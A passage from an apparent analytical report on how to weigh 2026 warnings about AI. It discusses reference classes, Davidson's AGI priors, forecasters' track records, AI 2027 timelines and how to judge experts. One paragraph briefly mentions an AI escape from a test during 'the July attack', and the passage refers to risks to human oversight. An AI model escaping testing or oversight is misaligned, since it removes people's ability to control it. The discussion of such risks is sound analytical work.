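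Both explanations give reasons to doubt that Engelbart's failure carries over to AI. A small team could not produce thousands of small insights, but a company running millions of AI researchers perhaps could. Chip-design software also left the thinking to engineers, so it never increased the supply of people who could design chips. The history of such tools is therefore good evidence about research that AI only partly automates, as AI companies' research is now. It would be much weaker evidence if AI took over the rest of the work.

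The count of past cases can also be read in favour of either side. Hanson notes that sets of tools often improve one another for a while, but that at most three such episodes in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. A sceptic can see three in many thousands as a tiny base rate, while somebody who thinks AI is more like farming and industry than like a better typewriter would compare it only with those few episodes, all of which sped up growth.

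### When an outside view is worth having

Hanson and Yudkowsky had been arguing about this since 2005, when Yudkowsky denied that there was any outside view of when advanced AI would arrive. *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Hanson, 2005) proposed building one by collecting all the cases in which somebody predicted an event and said it was unlike anything before, then counting how often the event happened. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of what he would find, and asked why he did not choose predictions by people whose names end in N. Yudkowsky argued that an outside view requires a class of past cases so obvious that a forecaster can simply look up what happened the last dozen times.

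Hanson answered that a crude outside view is still usually a big improvement, because inside views are so often bad. Simple statistical models regularly beat experts' intuition, even though the world is not simple. He also quoted Kahneman and Lovallo's warning that people strongly favour the inside view and will treat a problem as unique even when useful statistics exist. This is a reason for caution about claims that AI is a special case, since people whose projects failed probably thought those were special too.

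Yudkowsky set out his side more fully in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. He accepts that outside views work for Christmas shopping. In one experiment, people who had made detailed plans expected to finish more than a week before Christmas and people without such plans expected to finish four days before, but both groups finished about three days before. He compares this kind of forecasting to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. He argues that forecasting self-improving AI is nothing like this, because the past cases differ from one another and from AI.

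Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty of choosing a fair comparison with three rival classes for the intelligence explosion. A contributor to the forum LessWrong grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have supposedly never come true. Hanson grouped it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which sped up growth, and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky would have chosen the origin of life and the start of human design, which suggest that people who expect things to go on roughly as before will be badly wrong. He calls this exchange of favourite comparisons "reference class tennis" and would prefer to reason about causes and make weaker, vaguer predictions.

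In the comments on the post, Hanson complained that he had never tried to end the discussion and had spent more time than most on Yudkowsky's arguments. He described inside and outside views as two ends of a scale. An outside view relies on surface features whose usefulness is well known, while an inside view relies on longer chains of reasoning about hidden causes, any step of which may be wrong. Hanson wanted to know how accurate past predictions based on ideas such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" had been.

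Yudkowsky is right that experiments with shoppers and students don't justify ignoring the mechanics of AI research. They show that forecasts based on past cases beat detailed plans when there are many close cases, and here there aren't many. But Hanson's question is a good one, because reasoning about causes also has a track record, and in AI it includes many failed predictions. We can't use a rough comparison with history to distinguish a 5 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion from a 40 per cent chance, but it is a reason to be suspicious of anyone who is 99 per cent sure.

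The phrase "outside view" has become confusing, and *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) recommends dropping it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on the *AI 2027* scenario, had noticed people using the phrase for extending trends, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of its uses involved a reference class. The other methods can be sensible, but the experiments that gave the outside view its reputation did not test them. Kokotajlo wants people to name the method they are using, and to call a comparison with one or two loosely similar cases an analogy.

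A reviewer of the post disagreed, arguing that people misuse plenty of useful terms and that a permanent ban goes too far. *Model Combination and Adjustment* more mildly suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". Either change would improve the debate about AI, because a critic who says the warnings are overblown "on the outside view" may have counted forty past warnings, or may only mean that the warnings sound strange.

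### Combining several classes

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to use several reference classes at once to estimate the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He based the estimate only on the effort that had gone into AI and the fact that nobody had yet built AGI, deliberately leaving out how good AI was.

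The rule of succession is one way to estimate the chance of AGI from the record of past attempts. Researchers had been trying since 1956, so by 2020 they had failed for 64 years, and the rule gives about a 20 per cent chance of success by 2036. Davidson rejects that figure because the rule starts from a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year. In 1956, it would have given more than a 90 per cent chance of AGI within a decade, and few great technologies arrive so easily.

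Davidson therefore replaces the 50 per cent with a starting chance taken from history. If the chance in the first year is 1 in X, then in the version he prefers it falls to

1 ÷ (X + n)

after *n* years of failure. A starting chance of 1 in 300 drops only to 1 in 364 after 64 years, because someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. He used four classes to choose X.

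| Past cases | Chance of AGI in the first year of effort | How informative Davidson thinks they are |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tried to build | 1 in 300, or 1 in 50 on optimistic assumptions | Most informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Less than 1 in 130 | Somewhat |
| Other major technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Less than 1 in 100 | Weakly |
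| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least informative |

The best evidence on how long success takes comes from the conjectures, which are also the least like AGI. This problem is common because good statistics tend to exist only for frequent events, and the events we most want to forecast are rare. Davidson weighed the classes by judgement rather than with a formula, and settled on a starting chance of about 1 in 300. That gives a 4 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, whereas 1 in 50 would have given 12 per cent and 1 in 3,000 about half a per cent. Measuring effort by researchers' work or computing power instead of years raised the result, because both were growing fast. His overall estimate was 8 per cent, with a plausible range from 1 to 18.

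A critic quoted in *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the semi-informative priors method useless, arguing that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at inventing AGI. A defender replied that this assumption matters little because the result depends mostly on the reference classes, the sets of past cases used for comparison. That is true, but it also means that the mathematics cannot correct for a bad choice of classes.

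Unlike simple averaging, Davidson's method usefully allows classes to lose weight when they predict badly. Suppose somebody in 1956 had been 20 per cent sure that AGI was impossible and otherwise trusted the rule of succession. The rule implied that success would come so soon that 64 years of failure would have discredited it. By 2020 this person would have been more than 90 per cent sure that AGI was impossible, as Davidson points out in a discussion of his *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*. With a starting chance of 1 in 100 instead of the rule's 1 in 2, the figure would have been only 29 per cent, so starting with too optimistic an estimate can make someone too sceptical later.

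Davidson meant the 8 per cent as a starting point for people to adjust for other evidence. It dates from 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and a great deal of evidence has appeared since, including the rapid growth of METR's time horizons. Quoting the 8 per cent today without adjusting it would ignore that evidence.

### Choosing classes for the AI warnings

Historical comparisons are fairer when researchers write down what counts as a case before looking at how the cases turned out. AI Impacts did this when it looked for past efforts comparable to work on AI safety. Its criteria included a new kind of danger, little concern among leading scientists, little chance to learn from feedback, and action at least fifteen years before the expected event. It found four cases that fitted reasonably well. Three were efforts by Szilárd concerning atomic bombs, and the fourth was a 1914 novel by H.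 G. Wells that imagined them. Strict criteria avoid bias but may leave very few cases, and loosening them lets in cases that have less in common with AI.

AI Impacts' criteria can also go out of date. Warnings about AI no longer meet two of them, because leading scientists now sign the warnings and the people issuing them expect trouble within a few years. In both respects, the situation now resembles Szilárd's in 1939, when he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, more than his in 1934.

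Using several classes of past cases limits the damage from any bad one, but we still have to decide how much weight each deserves. The best guide is whether the causes of the old outcome are present in the new case. The GPT-2 warning came to nothing largely because the model was too weak to help propagandists much, which is no longer true of AI models. Recombinant DNA proved safe because the feared chain of events did not occur, even in hundreds of millions of experiments. With AI, at least one step in the feared chain, an escape from a test, already occurred in the July attack. But chip progress did not spiral out of control, partly because new ideas got harder to find, which is probably also true of AI research.

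With the illustrative counts, a person who gives scientists' warnings three times the weight of popular fears gets an estimate of 32 per cent, and someone who reverses the weights gets 14 per cent. They still disagree, but by much less than the people who chose 5 and 42, and they can now argue about the specific question of which causes the old cases share with AI.

They should then adjust their estimates for direct evidence. The size of the adjustment depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the warnings are right than if they are wrong. If both people put that ratio at two for the July attack, the estimate of 14 per cent rises to 24 and the estimate of 32 rises to 49. But each piece of evidence should count only once. A person who already gave more weight to the scientists' warnings because of the July attack should leave the estimate at 32 per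 cent.

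## Who has forecast AI progress well

Researchers have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s. Most of the early predictions were far too optimistic, and sceptics cite them as a reason to discount the warnings of 2026. In the past few years, though, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would progress.

### Predictions that came too early

Two pioneers of AI research made predictions that were wrong by decades. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating artificial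 intelligence within a generation.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year the forecaster was writing in. That is soon enough to be exciting but far enough away that few people will remember the prediction when the date passes. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of amateurs, but this was wrong. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts traced the finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

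The warnings of September 2026 differ from the usual forecasts of dates 20 years away. Amodei spoke of six to twelve months, so it will soon be clear whether he was right.

Geoffrey Hinton's error is more recent, and it matters more here because he co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues. In 2016 he said it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and that people should stop training radiologists at once. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed about 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told The New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

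The explanation is partly fair, since software now reads some kinds of scan very well. But Hinton had also given advice about how many radiologists hospitals would need, which depends on much more than reading images. Radiologists talk to patients and other doctors, decide which scans to do, and take legal responsibility for the result. Cheaper scans can also lead doctors to order more of them. Hinton had inferred how AI would change the world directly from what it could do, which Hanania warns against.

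Websites now grade such predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five by September, four of them as misses. The misses were Hinton's forecast, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and one of Amodei's about code. The only correct forecast was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One in five is a poor record, but the site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are rarely moderate.

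### The 2022 tournament

A fairer test asks many people the same questions in advance and scores all the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular dangers, such as AI or nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers.

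Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each gave to what actually happened on four tests.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

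The experts did better on AI, but perhaps only because specialists generally expect their own field to advance quickly, and AI happened to do so. Experts on climate technology also expected faster progress in their field than the superforecasters did, and this made them less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50.

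Across all the scored questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

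### Forecasts for 2025

Readers of the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, did much better at forecasting AI. At the end of 2024, the site asked them to predict how the next year would go, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI published the results.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
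| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecast for FrontierMath was very close, but some people were forecasting a rise only from 24 to 40 per cent. The best score was 2 per cent when the survey opened. OpenAI then announced that its o3 model had scored 24 per cent, and the organisers added that figure to the survey a few weeks after it opened. The forecasts for SWE-bench and Cybench missed in opposite directions.

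The group did worse on questions other than the benchmarks. They underestimated revenue by almost half and expected the public to worry about technology three times as much as it did. They also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its danger rating for biological and similar weapons from medium to high, which OpenAI did.

These forecasters were unusual. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. On the whole they did not exaggerate how fast AI would improve in a single year, though sceptics might expect people with those views to do so.

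But their success doesn't show that the rest of their outlook is right. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Someone can predict rising benchmark scores correctly and still think they are of little use for predicting when AI will replace people, as the economist Ege Erdil does.

### Experts keep getting overtaken

In a larger project, the Forecasting Research Institute is now surveying experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which introduced the project, drew on 339 experts. Its authors include Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, and Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as normal technology.

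The panel has already been too cautious at least twice. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best AI model to solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent within a few weeks of the survey closing. The advance may be smaller than the percentages suggest, because the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them.

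The second case is harder to explain away. In April and May 2026, the institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, a stricter version of METR's time horizon. AI could manage 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, so almost all the progress the panel expected over eight months had already happened.

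Superforecasters have noticed their mistakes. The same survey, reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, found that they expected AI to do eight-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Their median date for AGI, if it comes this century, was 2047. A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites an earlier survey in which the superforecasters' median was 2081. The two surveys defined AGI differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole 34-year difference.

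The institute corrected one set of results from the panel after readers objected, according to the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. It had asked people what share of the panel would eventually say that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and then reported the answers as probabilities. But someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

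### Benjamin Todd's comparison

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked a range of forecasts against the previous 18 months of AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever the leaders said would happen in six months has taken six to eighteen months.

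Todd has a stake in the finding that nearly everyone was too cautious. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the industry's hype, so the finding vindicates him. It also makes AGI, the subject of his newsletter, more important. In his favour, he reports his own failures at length, and the Forecasting Research Institute chose the questions for his formal forecasts.

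The worst of those failures was on FrontierMath. Todd joined the institute's panel in August 2025 and forecast a score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists did. AI had reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Before 2025 began, the AI Digest's readers had forecast 40 per cent for that year, so on this question a group of mostly junior enthusiasts easily beat a panel of established experts who had several more months of evidence.

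The choice of questions still favours Todd's conclusion. Most are about benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue, which have both grown extremely fast. He mentions only briefly that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Cautious forecasters would have looked much better if most of the questions had been about the economy. Even on revenue, Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by then, but the two had already passed $100 billion by July.

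The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd himself had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted progress like this in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy".

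Grading forecasts only by whether they came true on time can hide how large an error is. *2025 in AI predictions* grades as false Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. OpenAI published its solution to one about nine months after that deadline. The typical researcher in the 2024 survey was wrong by about 28 years, but nobody would have graded that answer until the 2050s if AI had not proved it wrong first. A list of expired deadlines therefore includes the errors of people who expected too much progress but misses many made by people who expected too little. Marcus does better on the same list, which grades as correct his prediction that no AI system would complete more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of 2025.

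### Amodei's forecast about code

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Fore (2025) reported this at the time as a bold prediction in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*.

The forecast had not come true by September. When The Information asked Claude to grade it, Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI was writing 20 to 25 per cent of the code that companies put into use. That is weak evidence, because it is only a chatbot's reading of industry surveys. Stronger evidence came in October, when Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* found that the forecast was probably false in any straightforward sense even for Anthropic, although Amodei had called it "absolutely true". Redwood Research concluded that people shouldn't put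 much trust in his offhand statements.

In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote that "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code was AI-generated (Fortune, 2026). Later that year The Next Web still gave a figure of 80 per cent, so Cherny was probably exaggerating or counting differently. The most reliable figure comes from Anthropic's securities filing, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. The filing gives a share of over 90 per cent for September 2026, 18 months after the forecast. So Amodei's forecast came true at Anthropic, but up to a year later than he predicted. He had not limited the forecast to his own company, and these figures don't show whether he was right about the rest of the industry.

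Company leaders have done worse at predicting the effects of AI on jobs. Altman said in 2026 that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*. Amodei has also softened his 2025 warning that AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, though that forecast still has time to come true. Both men changed their tone shortly before their companies planned to sell shares, which made alarming talk about jobs less convenient.

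Two more of Amodei's forecasts will reach their deadlines within months. In January 2026 he said in Davos that AI might be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of software engineers' work from start to finish. Sengupta, in *Anthropic CEO's chilling prediction*, quotes him as adding "I think… I don't know", which will make the forecast hard to score. Anthropic's official position is less hedged. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave reasons to doubt this. AI's results in mathematics now make the forecast look better than it did then, but they cover only one discipline.

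### Too sure on both sides

In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. He asked them to answer with ranges they were 90 per cent sure would contain the truth. One question was what percentage of human competitors the best AI system would beat in a major programming contest.

If people judged their own uncertainty well, about nine in ten of their ranges would contain the right answer. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) showed, before the answers were known, that readers' ranges would fall short of this. On the programming question, many readers gave ranges so narrow and so far apart that at least half of all the ranges had to be wrong, whatever the result, even though anyone could have been safe by answering "between 0 and 100".

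Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and among those who thought language models would never be useful. His readers chose to take part, and they may not have thought hard about all 30 questions. But the finding still counts against certainty in either direction, even if one side later turns out to be closer.

Groups of forecasters seem to judge uncertainty better than individuals do. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the crowds' probabilities implied, but the forecasts were systematically biased on some subjects, including some highly consequential ones.

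### What a good record is worth

If the four surprising AI results in the 2022 tournament were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in the table. The product would be about 1 in 500 for the experts and about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, so the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

But the results were not independent, because all four depended on how quickly language models improved. Anyone who learned that AI had done surprisingly well on MATH would have raised their forecast for MMLU. If the first result were enough to predict the other three, all four together would be no stronger evidence than one, and would favour the experts by only 2 or 4 to 1. The right figure is between that and the figure for independent results. Todd's comparison has the same problem, since a person who correctly guessed in 2025 that progress would stay fast would have done well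 on most of his benchmarks.

Success on one kind of question also may not carry over to another. AI Digest's readers predicted benchmarks well and revenue badly, and company leaders have predicted AI's capabilities better than its effects on employment. Even a small change in a question's form can matter. AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. Warnings about AI depend on many conditional questions, such as what would happen to human oversight if AI took over most research.

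In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. The experts had been less wrong about AI's progress, but that does little to support their higher figure. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on short-run questions with their estimates of long-run risks, every correlation was close to zero.

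That result supports neither camp. It is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the scored questions ranged from hydrogen prices to nuclear weapons, and someone could do well overall without understanding AI. A study limited to AI questions might find a connection. Until one does, superforecasters' general accuracy is not a reason to dismiss the danger, and the experts' better forecasts of test scores don't establish it.

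Forecasts of rare disasters are hard to judge by track record. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2 per cent a year. Someone who forecasts zero every year still has an 82 per cent chance of a perfect record after ten years, and if no catastrophe happens, someone who correctly forecasts 2 per cent will look slightly alarmist. The institute found that assuming no change did well in its tournament partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

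Extending a trend, the other simple rule, has worked well for AI capabilities, but it can't settle claim 3, that the speed-up feeds on itself. People who accept the claim expect progress to accelerate beyond the current trend, while people who reject it may expect the trend to continue or slow down. Being right every year by extending the trend wouldn't give a forecaster special knowledge of when it will change.

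### A forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has made the most detailed forecasts of automated AI research. Kokotajlo had a good record before he founded the group. In 2021 he wrote a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026, which Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, calls a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed. Alexander helped write *AI 2027* and is not neutral, but anyone can compare the 2021 account with what happened. Eli Lifland, another member of the group, ranked first in a forecasting competition run by RAND, a policy research organisation.

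The group has changed its dates several times, and in both directions.

| Date of forecast | What the group expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI takes over AI research in 2027 as the single likeliest year, though the authors' median dates were later |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's date moves to around 2030, and the group's model gives superintelligence in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
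| August 2026 | Dates move slightly earlier, and Kokotajlo gives even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The first row often causes confusion. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) in November 2025, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median. The two can differ widely. If someone gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and spreads the rest thinly over the next thirty years, 2027 is their most likely year, but they think AI will probably arrive later. In January, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported that the group had delayed its "doom timeline", but part of the apparent delay came from comparing a most likely year with later medians. Kokotajlo did say that progress was somewhat slower than in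 the scenario, and that his own dates had moved back slightly.

The scenario's accuracy so far depends on the measure. Todd says that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it described, making it one of the most accurate forecasts he checked. It underestimated how much AI companies would earn. In the scenario, the largest earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, whereas Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Naam replies that, judging by data from inside OpenAI and Google, the scenario greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks AI could complete.

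Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November. They all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it, even if those researchers were the best in the world. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

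Their most important evidence was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model, Kokotajlo's, gave a less than 4 per cent chance of such a large effect by November.

An outcome that unlikely is a good reason to think the model was wrong, as the group now does, but also a reason to check the outcome. If Anthropic's total speed-up was only 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution would have been far smaller. Outsiders also still can't check the evidence that Anthropic removed.

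Lifland and colleagues extrapolated in several other ways, with similar results. Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste (its ability to pick experiments worth running) gives July or September 2027. Extending the trend in staff's self-reported productivity gives mid-2028, and extending the share of Anthropic's work that AI has automated gives late 2027. These methods draw heavily on Anthropic's recent figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If Anthropic had an unusually good year, several of them will be wrong for the same reason.

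Other people who take the danger seriously are less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report after ignoring months of similar news from AI companies.

The forecast has a date, so it can be scored, but one result would be more informative than the other. If AI surpasses top experts at virtually everything before 2028, that will favour, by 13 to 1, a member of the group who gave it a 65 per cent chance over a sceptic who gave it 5 per cent. If it doesn't, the result will favour the sceptic by less than 3 to 1, because the group's member had already allowed a 35 per cent chance of that. It would therefore be only moderate evidence against the people who made the forecast.

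The forecast also depends on nobody deliberately slowing AI development by much. If companies adopt Amodei's speed limits next year and no superhuman AI researcher appears, the forecasters could say that this condition was not met, and sceptics could say that the limits made no difference. Both sides would do well to agree now on how large a slowdown would invalidate the forecast.

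## How much weight each group's word deserves

Forecasting records are little help with claims 4 and 5, about human oversight and catastrophe, so readers need other ways to decide whom to believe. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between experts who disagree. He suggests looking at the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

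### Arguments, credentials and track records

Laypeople can't check most of an expert's argument. Few could say, for example, whether r, the returns to research effort, is closer to 1 or to 2. But they can see how each side deals with objections. If one expert answers nearly all the other's objections and the other leaves most unanswered, Goldman takes this as some evidence that the first expert knows more. He puts much less trust in quick and polished answers, because debaters and well-coached witnesses learn to give them.

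Chan and colleagues do fairly well on this test because they list the obstacles to an intelligence explosion themselves. Thorstad also does fairly well, going through the arguments for an explosion before rejecting them. The investor Brad Gerstner, who called the fears complete nonsense, gave listeners almost nothing to assess. Hubinger's short post, which put the chance of extinction above 10 per cent, gave readers little more.

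Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement among experts, because the people who award them vouch for someone's command of the field. They are worth only as much as the field's knowledge. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had many credentials but much less proven skill. A machine learning prize shows that the winner understands machine learning, but nobody awards a credential for predicting what superhuman AI would do to governments, because nobody has shown that they can predict it.

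Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because laypeople can often check an answer that they could never have worked out. Hardly anyone in 2000 could have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. An astronomer who is repeatedly right about eclipses therefore demonstrates expertise even to people who know no astronomy. Laypeople can check forecasts of benchmark scores, or of how much code AI will write, in the same way, but they can't do this with a forecast of extinction.

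### What each group is expert in

Goldman defines an expert as someone who holds many true beliefs about a subject and can use them to answer new questions about it. By that definition, asking whether someone is an expert on "AI risk" in general makes little sense, because the five claims involve software engineering, economics, computer security, virology, military strategy and government, and no one has mastered them all. Hinton's forecast about radiologists, for example, went wrong because he knew much more about image recognition than about hospitals.

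| Group | Best placed to judge | Has no special knowledge of | Main interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company researchers | What unreleased models can do, and how much they help (claims 1 and 2) | How governments, markets and armies would react | Pay, shares and pride in their work |
| Academics | Flaws in published evidence, and their own specialities | What is happening inside the companies | Grants and standing among colleagues |
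| Investors | Revenue, costs and demand | Oversight and catastrophe | The value of their holdings |
| Independent evaluators | How to test models and read a company's records | The later steps to catastrophe | Donations, and access to the companies |
| The public | Trust, everyday usefulness, and what risks people will accept | Unreleased models | Jobs, bills and safety |

Claim 5 falls outside the main expertise of every group in the table. An academic virologist can judge whether AI would make a pandemic easier to cause, and a military historian can judge how states react to a rival's sudden lead, but each sees only part of the problem. Share prices offer little guidance either, because nobody could collect on a bet that humans will go extinct, so prices could stay high even if many shareholders were privately worried.

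O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a finding from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step away. Executives, investors and commentators are often one step away, so their confidence deserves less weight, whether they are promising great benefits or dismissing dangers.

Technical knowledge also doesn't give anyone special authority over values. A researcher may be right that a project carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, but everyone who would have to live with that risk should have a say in whether the benefits justify it.

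### What "it is marketing" can and cannot achieve

Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38 per cent of the time, compared with only 5 per cent for those funded by drug companies. Part of the gap may be because companies chose to study drugs they already expected to do well. Even so, a reader should give a lot of weight to a company-funded study that criticises a drug and very little to one that praises it.

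Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can express how much an interested person's word is worth:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning, if the danger is real) ÷ P(warning, if it is not).

The last two terms make up the likelihood ratio. In an invented example, a reader starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the danger is real, a probability of 20 per cent. A company then issues a warning. The reader thinks the chance of the company issuing it was 80 per cent if the danger is real and 40 per cent if it is not. The ratio is 2, so the odds rise to 1 to 2, or 33 per cent. The table shows what happens when only the 40 per cent figure changes.

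| Chance of the warning if there is no danger | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 20% | 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 40% | 2 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 60% | 1.3 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
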